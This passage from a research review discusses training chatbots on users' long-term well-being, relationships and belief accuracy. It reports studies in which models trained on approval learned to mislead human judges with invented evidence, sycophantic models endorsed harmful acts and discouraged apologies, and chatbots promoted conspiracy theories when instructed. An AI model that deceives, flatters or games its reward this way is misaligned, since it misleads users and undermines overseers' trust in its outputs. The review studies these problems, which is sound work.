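The harm may come from the assignment rather than from AI itself. Participants had to bring up a personal matter every day, and Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes prolong rumination. In the two British trials, people who discussed personal matters did slightly worse, at least at first, than those who discussed policy or hobbies, which fits this explanation. A group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would help separate the effect of the assignment from that of AI. The measures were also short. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists a three-item loneliness scale and single questions about life satisfaction and about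 the previous day's happiness and depression.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include a journal group. For two weeks, 296 first-year students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but with about 100 students per group, the trial could have missed a difference of 0.3 SD.

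These results seem to conflict with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week. But loneliness also fell in that study's control group, and the analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. The journal version, published in 2026, refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness". A chatbot can reduce loneliness slightly each day without making someone less lonely a month later.

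The longest study followed people for a year but was not randomized. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Participants answered questions four times and used chatbots as they normally would, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but something else, such as a breakup, can still cause both changes.

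The results depended on the questionnaire. When a single question about emotional isolation was used, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When a broader measure of social connection was used, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The disagreement is a practical problem for developers, because training on one measure would penalize an effect that the other barely detects.

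### How many users a comparison needs

The differences between chatbots in these trials were mostly 0.1 SD or less. A developer who wants to train for well-being would therefore need to detect effects of around 0.05 SD. With *n* people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the real effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

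n per group = 2 × 2.8² / effect²

| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |

Halving the effect a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. The French trial had about 6,200 people in each group, just enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD if nearly all of them answered the final survey.

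Using people's scores from before the trial can considerably reduce the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in well-being consists of stable differences between people. If the scores before and after have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts 6,300 to about 3,200. Kirk and colleagues did better than this. With about 800 people on each side of their main comparison, their interval was ±0.05 SD, when it would normally be about ±0.10 SD. Halving the interval normally requires four times as many people, so with similar questionnaires a developer might need only about 1,600 people per group.

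Testing 20 new versions against the current one takes 21 groups, or about 132,000 people without the adjustment. Even if all the versions were equally good, one of the 20 comparisons would, on average, show a difference by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% takes about 12,000 people per group, or 250,000 in total. With the adjustment, the total falls to perhaps 63,000. A university could not find that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

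A developer who has to release one of the versions anyway only needs to choose better than at random, which doesn't require statistical significance. Suppose the true effects of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 0.03 SD, and 1,000 people test each version. Without the adjustment, the top-scoring version will on average look 0.08 SD better than the typical one but actually be 0.04 SD better. A perfect test would pick a version that is 0.056 SD better, so 20,000 people are enough for about two-thirds of the possible benefit. But if the versions don't differ at all, the winner will still look about 0.06 SD better by luck, and the developer may believe that well-being has improved.

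Dropout can easily produce a bias of 0.05 SD, however many users take part. If one version drives away 5% of its users and they score 1 SD below average, the average among the rest rises by about 0.05 SD. The trials by Luettgau, Kirk and Akbulut lost 5–10% of their participants and found no difference in dropout between groups, but they paid people to stay. Ordinary users have less reason to answer a questionnaire a month later, especially if they have stopped using the chatbot.

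Waiting for well-being scores would also slow training. The counseling model that began so many replies with "Okay" was trained for 200 steps. If each step required a four-week wait for scores, the same run would take about 15 years. A developer could use fewer, larger steps, but the model would then change more between checks.

Well-being might give a stronger signal in people who have more room to improve. Most participants in these trials came from the general population, whereas Therabot's users had significant symptoms. Detecting an effect as large as Therabot's 0.6 SD on depression takes only about 45 people per group. But the Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, and the difference between two good versions of Therabot would probably be much smaller.

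## Relationships with other people

A well-being questionnaire covers only the user, but a chatbot's advice can also help or harm the other person in a relationship, who may never have used the chatbot. Better relationships are therefore harder to measure and train on than better moods.

### What researchers can measure

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with their partner. According to *Time for a Measurement Check-Up*, the developers of the Couples Satisfaction Index pooled 180 questions from existing scales and used statistical methods to find the most informative ones. One question asks how often things between the partners are going well. The shortest version has four questions. *Association of relationship satisfaction with blood pressure* gives its usual range as 0 to 21, with 13.5 or lower indicating a distressed relationship. But a high score doesn't show how the partners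 treat each other, since someone may be satisfied because their partner always gives in.

Researchers can also ask how willing someone is to apologize or make up after a conflict. They can ask this minutes after a conversation with the AI, which would suit a training process, but people don't always do what they intend. Time spent with others is easy to count but doesn't show how that time went. Reports from the other person are the best check on whether the user has changed, but that person has to agree to take part.

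### Affirmation and apology

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 11,587 prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

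A third set came from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether someone behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. In the top reply, a human explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

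In the study's headline figure, models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% by design, and a new group of people would probably have approved of some of the posts. But the researchers report that the result also held with other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers.

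They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how users of the approving chatbot differed from users of the disapproving one on seven-point scales.

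| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |

In the imagined dilemmas, approval had even larger effects on certainty (+1.55 and +2.07) and willingness to repair (−1.04 and −1.34). When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether participants thought a human had written it significantly affected these judgments.

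Researchers assigned the chatbots at random, and the replies that earned higher ratings also made people less willing to make up. This is unusually direct evidence that people can prefer replies that work against their relationships. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by user rating would pick the one that discouraged apologies more. The researchers did not train a model, but the simulated-user experiments described earlier show that training on such ratings can produce agreeable models.

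Willingness to repair would also be a poor reward. In the imagined dilemmas the user was at fault, so disapproval was fair, but in the real conflicts nobody established who was to blame. Suppose 60 of 100 users have wronged someone and the other 40 have been wronged. A chatbot that blames all 100 may lead to the most apologies, including some from users who did nothing wrong.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

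### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Disapproval may therefore explain much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies asked different questions.

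In a longer trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 SD). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a reward based on that time would not have reflected this difference.

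The likely explanation is that friends and family compared less favorably with the sycophantic chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points better understood by those in their lives than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

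Anthropic has trained its models to resist this preference. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back unusually often when discussing relationships, and Claude had only their side of the story. The company created artificial scenarios with this kind of pressure, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against its written principles. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the models may have contributed.

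This trains Claude on the quality of its replies rather than on outcomes. The grader can reward Claude for admitting that it has heard only one side, but has no access to what the other person would have said. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts don't show what users did next and suggests follow-up interviews.

### Two weeks without AI

A chatbot can also affect the relationships of people who don't ask it about them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or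 personal reflection.

The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, in SDs.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 (not significant) |

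The gap in time spent socializing grew significantly over the two weeks. Emotional state, general well-being and working time did not differ significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the two-week group described an improvement and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI.

The software could check whether people used ChatGPT, but the social outcomes were all self-reported. Participants knew how long they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The researchers had the control group abstain for a day to reduce such expectations, but this could not hide which group people were in. The two-week group could also earn $80 for complying, while the others could earn $5.71.

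Dropout was also uneven, with 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the control group missing the final survey of the two-week period. By a rough calculation, this could create a false effect of 0.10 SD only if the extra people who left the control group had improved by about 0.7 SD more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely in two weeks, and a reanalysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results.

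The effects deserve attention, but the estimates are imprecise. The reported P values imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD for the first loneliness result and −0.30 to −0.03 SD for the second, so the apparent growth in the effect may be due to chance. It is also unclear why the difference lasted. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference.

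The trial compares life with a chatbot to life without one, as the definition of growth requires, but it can't show how a better-designed chatbot would do. Zhao and colleagues suggest building assistants that actively support social interaction. Testing such an assistant would require a trial that compares it with both ordinary ChatGPT and no AI.

If the loneliness comes from no longer needing to ask other people for help, friendlier replies won't reduce it. A model rewarded for users' in-person contact might learn to be less useful. For example, when asked for a recipe, it could tell the user to call his mother. Some users would enjoy the call, but the loneliest may have nobody to call.

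### The person outside the chat

A reward based on the user's satisfaction can favor advice that harms the user's partner. Suppose Sam uses a chatbot and his wife, Priya, does not. The table compares a chatbot that helps Sam win arguments with one that helps him listen, using invented scores on the 16-question version of the Couples Satisfaction Index, which runs from 0 to 81.

| | Sam | Priya | Average |
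|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Chatbot that helps him win | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| Chatbot that helps him listen | 55 | 63 | 59 |

Sam's score is higher with the first chatbot, but the couple's average is higher with the second. *A randomized controlled trial of a 5‐year marriage checkup booster session* uses a stricter test, counting a couple as distressed if either partner scores below 51.5. By that test, only the second chatbot brings Sam and Priya out of distress. But a developer needs Priya's answers to use either the average or the stricter test, and she may not want a company to measure her marriage.

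Breakups cause another problem, because people who have left a partner can no longer rate the relationship. Suppose 80 of 100 users score 16 on the four-question version and 20 score 8, for an average of 14.4. If those 20 leave their partners and drop out of the data, the average rises to 16 although no relationship has improved. A chatbot trained on that average could learn to break up unhappy couples. If the developer counts each breakup as 0 instead, the average falls to 12.8, and the chatbot could learn to discourage people from leaving violent partners.

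After a breakup there is no relationship left to rate, but people's distress can still be measured. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had one chatbot session with people who only answered questionnaires, and measured their distress a week later. A distress score doesn't show whether the breakup was a good idea, since someone who has just left an abusive partner may be very distressed but much safer.

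More contact with other people isn't always better for a user. Someone who stops visiting a relative who insults her may be better off. The developer could let users choose their own goals in advance, such as seeing friends more often or arguing less, but someone in a controlling relationship may choose a goal that suits the other person.

### Trials of relationship coaching

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of an AI relationship coach. It analyzed 258 people with a specific problem in their relationship, who were randomly assigned to a single session with the chatbot or to a writing exercise that asked them to view a disagreement as a neutral observer would. Each took up to about half an hour.

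Over two weeks, relationship satisfaction rose from 15.89 to 16.46 in the chatbot group and from 16.58 to 16.95 in the writing group. The chatbot's advantage was 0.2 points, or about 0.05 SD, and was not statistically significant. Thirteen of the 14 outcomes improved across the two groups, but the study had no untreated group, so this could be regression to the mean. Users rated their working relationship with the chatbot at 4.75 out of 6, but a developer could have learned little from that rating about the chatbot's advantage over a writing exercise.

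Only one partner answered the questions. The researchers also excluded people who reported domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse. This was sensible for safety, but the trial therefore provides no evidence about users who might be better off leaving their partner.

Longer programs can have larger effects. *When ELIZA meets therapists* reports gains in relationship satisfaction of 0.46 and 0.36 SD for two online programs with human coaches. A trial needs only about 75 to 120 people per group to detect effects of that size. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* notes that completion falls to 6% without coaching, so a chatbot that kept couples in the program could be valuable even if its advice were ordinary.

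Two small studies involved both partners in a couple. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, compared three versions of a chatbot that guided 36 couples through personal questions. Closeness reliably increased only with the version that prompted partners to support each other. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a messaging app that interrupts aggressive messages and suggests gentler wording. In staged arguments, people reported better communication with its more detailed guidance than without it. The staged arguments excluded the most threatening topics, and only seven couples completed the four-week test with real conflicts, too few for a statistical comparison.

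No trial seems to have surveyed both partners weeks or months after AI relationship coaching. Until one does, a developer who trains a model on users' satisfaction cannot tell whether the users' partners are worse off as a result. Developers could survey couples in which both partners volunteer, have each partner answer privately, and use the answers to evaluate the model but not to train it. These couples would probably get along better than average, so the results might not apply to couples in serious trouble.

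Frequency of use would be a misleading substitute for users' own reports about their relationships. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half the participants said AI had little or no effect on their relationships. Others said it had helped, and some of them now used it less because they had learned to communicate well on their own. These users described growth, but a developer tracking return visits would see only a drop in use.

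## Accurate beliefs as a reward

Beliefs have an advantage over moods and marriages as a training target because many of them can be checked against what happens. If a chatbot convinces a user that it will probably rain tomorrow, the developer can check the next day whether it rained. The developer could reward the chatbot when its users' beliefs are more accurate than those of similar people who didn't use it. This requires a way to score beliefs that people aren't certain of.

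### Scoring a forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple method in 1950. The forecaster states a probability and receives a penalty, now called the Brier score:

penalty = (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.64.

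Under this rule, people do best on average by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the penalty they should expect is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what they state, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The table shows why the squaring matters, using the example of someone who believes an event is 70% likely.

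| Stated forecast | Expected penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without squaring, the best forecast is 1.0, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, deliberately used an improper rule when they paid students to judge whether computer programs were correct. A judgment made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a judgment made with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A student who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty but $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as true probabilities.

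The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives the correct answer a chance of 1 in 10,000 gets a Brier penalty of almost 1 but a logarithmic score of −9.2.

### Training a model on its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first direct attempt to train a language model on the accuracy of its readers' beliefs. The goal was for readers to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers they consider 70% likely are right.

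The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and first taught it to express doubt. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merged them into one. Claude attached a confidence level to each claim based on how many of the eight paragraphs made it, so a claim that appeared in six might become "75% likely". The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

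Reinforcement learning came next:

1. The researchers turn a trivia question into a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples becomes a request to write about that book.
2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader gets the question and the paragraph, lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and gives each a probability.
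4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer.

The correct answer is *Treasure Island*. If a paragraph leads the reader to assign it a 60% probability, the paragraph scores −0.51. At 90%, it scores −0.11. A paragraph that names only a different book scores −9.2, the lowest score the researchers allowed.

The simulated reader consisted of two small models that imitated Claude's forecasts, and a model in training could have exploited the reader's mistakes. A paragraph might, for example, lead the reader to give 90% to each of two books, which would earn −0.11 whichever book was right. The researchers therefore subtracted five times the gap between the sum of the probabilities and 1, which would take four points from that paragraph. They also penalized the model for drifting far from its earlier behavior. The training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs, or 768,000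 readings, far more than people could have supplied.

Ten paid readers then judged paragraphs on about 1,000 new trivia questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the readers' confidence and the share of answers that were right, measured within groups of forecasts with similar confidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be factually correct | 59.6% | 0.404 |
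| Taught to express doubt | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Also trained on readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first model's answers contained almost no expressions of doubt, so readers treated nearly all of them as certain, and their calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from training the model to express doubt, before any reinforcement learning. The reward for readers' forecasts then lowered the error from 0.163 to 0.116. This drop is modest but probably real, because the error fell by a similar amount, from 0.166 to 0.108, in a test with a simulated reader on more than 11,000 questions.

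The benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical questions, the fully trained model was right 39% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.342, better than the factual model's 0.620 but still large enough to badly mislead anyone who relied on its percentages. The model also wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on. In one, it was unsure whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne came from Ireland or Scotland (he is South African), but it was certain that he had profoundly influenced Formula 1. Vague claims are easier to get right, and Band and colleagues think this is partly why their models' biographies were more accurate than the factual model's.

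The human test measured how readers interpreted the text more than what they believed. They were told to ignore what they already knew and to take the text literally. They were also shown the correct answer so that they could mark whether the paragraph's top answer was right. A real user might distrust the chatbot, skip the percentages, or remember only the name of the book a week later.

Later training methods mostly score the model's confidence in its own answers and do not consider the reader. *SanSi* (2026) explains why such methods are necessary. If a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it gets the highest average reward by putting all its probability on its best guess, so it does not learn how sure to be. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. The penalty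 for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score. *LoVeC* (2025) scores the confidence of each statement in a longer text.

These methods are simpler because they need no simulated reader, but they can't detect when a user misreads the text. A model might correctly label a claim 60% likely in a paragraph that otherwise makes it sound certain. No follow-up work seems to have rewarded a model for the accuracy of its readers' forecasts, or tested whether such training makes real users' beliefs more accurate.

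### Beliefs can move in either direction

Chatbots can change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the effect had not measurably faded two months later.

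Costello and colleagues published corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 but still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false.

Chatbots can also make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The table shows how belief changed with three versions of GPT-4o.

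| | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. People rated the version that promoted the theory as having stronger arguments and giving them more new information. An analysis of all four experiments found a small advantage for the version that argued against the theory, so ratings are at best an unreliable guide to accuracy.

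Telling the model to be accurate reduced the harm by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory. But the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points. Rewarding a chatbot for true statements would therefore not be enough, which supports scoring the reader's conclusions, as Band and colleagues did.

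The fourth experiment compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a model resists such instructions therefore depends on how its developer trains it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closer to optimizing for belief change itself. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, they used it to pick the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This didn't retrain the chatbot, but it favored persuasive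 replies much as training on the same reward would.

With Llama models, selecting replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructing chatbots to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but also less accurate. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% with other instructions.

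The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims. A Llama model told to invent evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Models trained to imitate the most persuasive conversations became more accurate, though not significantly more persuasive. Rewarding a model for changing minds is dangerous because it gives the model no reason to check its claims.

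Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages. Their reward model was based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. People had three minutes to judge each answer. The share of answers they accepted was 9.4 percentage points higher after the model was trained, but the share that were correct barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after. The trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent.

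The researchers had not asked the model to mislead anyone. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, its answers improved and its errors fooled people far less often. Band and colleagues trained the same small model but based the reward on comparing the reader's forecast with the correct answer, so misleading the reader lowered the reward.

### Who chooses the questions

Including the correct answer in the reward encourages accuracy only in the beliefs that someone asks about. When Band and colleagues trained their model, each request for a paragraph was a reworded test question, so the prompt always indicated what the reader would need to know. A real user who asks about a medicine may later need to know the dose, a side effect or the price. A model trained on predictable questions could learn to cover the fact likely to be tested and neglect the rest.

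A skewed set of questions can also leave users with a distorted picture, even if each of their beliefs is true. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions about two political parties, and 90 of the true answers embarrass the same party. A chatbot trained on these questions might teach its users nothing false, but they would still come away with an unfair view of that party.

The proportion of true and false claims also matters. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories in the 2026 study by Costello and colleagues false and only 2% true, so a chatbot that argued against every theory would rarely have been wrong. Training on such a set would reward blanket disbelief, and users might then also dismiss the rare real conspiracy, such as Watergate.

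Developers also need questions with known answers, such as trivia, which make up a small and unusual part of what people ask. There is no answer key for whether someone should move to another city for a job. The biomedical results show that calibration can get much worse from one scorable subject to another. A developer wouldn't know whether training had helped or harmed on subjects nobody can score.

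### Deference and understanding

A user can also score well by repeating whatever the chatbot says. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and one user adopts each of its answers with 90% confidence. That user's average Brier penalty is 0.09. Another user studies the evidence and is right 80% of the time, with 80% confidence, for an average penalty of 0.16. The first user earns the higher reward, but can't tell which answers are wrong and may do poorly without the chatbot.

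People often seem to defer to AI. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing position in 21% of cases. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Their trust would have made their beliefs more accurate with an honest chatbot and less accurate with a dishonest one.

Accuracy and understanding sometimes improve together. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways AI can help users evaluate information. Guiding users through an explanation produced the largest gains in accuracy and the deepest reflection, but it ranked only third in user preference. In that setting, rewarding accuracy would also have encouraged reflection, unlike rewarding user preference.

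A developer can test users' understanding by asking them related questions that the conversation didn't cover, without letting them use the chatbot. Exams without AI test skills in the same way. The 2024 study by Costello and colleagues did something similar. After people discussed one conspiracy theory with a chatbot, their belief in 15 well-known ones fell by about 3 points on average. They may have learned to weigh evidence better, or just become more skeptical of conspiracy theories in general. Asking about some true theories as well would help distinguish these explanations.

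### Matters without an answer key

The answers to some questions are not yet known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested similar conversations within days of two attacks, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more than in control groups. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on facts than in earlier studies and more on urging caution.

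Caution may well have been good advice, but the experiment could measure only whether belief fell, not whether it became more accurate. A proper scoring rule could credit someone for moving from 80% to 50%, but only once the answer was known. The later effects were also mixed. People who had discussed the first assassination attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect hidden truths after the second attempt two months later, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church.

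Other questions never get an answer. Two people can agree on every forecast about rent control and still vote differently, because one cares more about current tenants and the other about people looking for a home. A developer could treat expert opinion as the correct answer, but the chatbot would then learn to move users toward the experts' views, even when the experts were wrong.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes the more modest rule that a chatbot should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a user's preferences, as measured against an "appropriate evidential standard". This is safer than maximizing agreement with an answer key, but whoever sets the standard still decides what counts as an error.

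### Random questions, asked late

One way to address these objections is to keep the test questions secret. The developer could draw them at random from a large pool after the conversation ends, ask the user a week later, and score the answers. Questions about future events would work best, because even the developer wouldn't know the correct answers until after the user had made a forecast.

Testing users later, on questions chosen after the conversation, would solve some of the problems. The chatbot couldn't drill users on specific questions in advance, so it would do better by informing them broadly. The reward could also cover questions whose answers aren't known yet, such as next year's inflation rate. Beliefs that fade quickly would earn less credit because of the delay. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

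But someone still has to write the pool, and random draws from a skewed pool are just as skewed on average. Users can also score well without learning anything about the subjects in the pool. If 90% of the events in it don't happen, a chatbot can teach users to answer 10% to everything, which would give them an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for people who always say 50%. The developer would have to credit only improvements over always answering 10%.

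Random questions also require a much larger sample. Suppose a conversation lowers the Brier penalty by 0.05 on questions related to it, and penalties have an SD of 0.25. By the formula used for well-being, comparing two chatbots on related questions takes about 390 people per group, each answering one question. If only one question in 50 is related to the conversation, the average improvement falls to 0.001, and the comparison takes nearly a million people per group. Asking only about the topic of the conversation avoids this, but then the chatbot can raise its score by steering users to easy topics. The developer could prevent that by choosing the topic based on the user's first message, before the chatbot replies.

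The pool would have to exclude questions about the user's own life, because believing a forecast can make it come true. If a chatbot convinces a student that she will fail an exam, she may stop studying and fail.

Asking the questions later also doesn't rule out deference, because a user who remembers the chatbot's answer scores as well as one who understands it. After a conversation about inflation in Britain, the developer could also ask about inflation in Japan. A user who had learned how interest rates affect prices might do a little better on that question than one who had only memorized a figure for Britain.

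## Proposals to train on long-term outcomes

Questioning users a week after a conversation is a small-scale way to turn a later outcome into a reward. On a larger scale, Anderson and colleagues propose a chatbot mode that developers would train and test for long-term well-being, and OpenAI is building tools to track students' learning over months. OpenAI wants to use the results to improve its models. Neither plan has yet led to published results from a model trained on long-term outcomes.

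### A well-being mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary chatbot unchanged, since immediate preference works reasonably well for code, summaries and looking things up. They ask each provider to add at least one widely available mode for people who want help with relationships, habits or hard decisions. They define well-being as how well someone's life goes over time, which can include discomfort now, as when an athlete trains hard.

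A developer of such a mode has to decide when to measure success, whose interests count and what role the chatbot plays, all of which current training sets by default.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| When | The user's approval at the end of a turn | Clarity, regret and progress toward goals, measured later |
| Who | The current user | Also other people, shared facts, and fairness in who gets agreement or pushback |
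| How | Does as the user asks unless a safety rule intervenes | The user picks a role, and the chatbot may disagree if it gives reasons |

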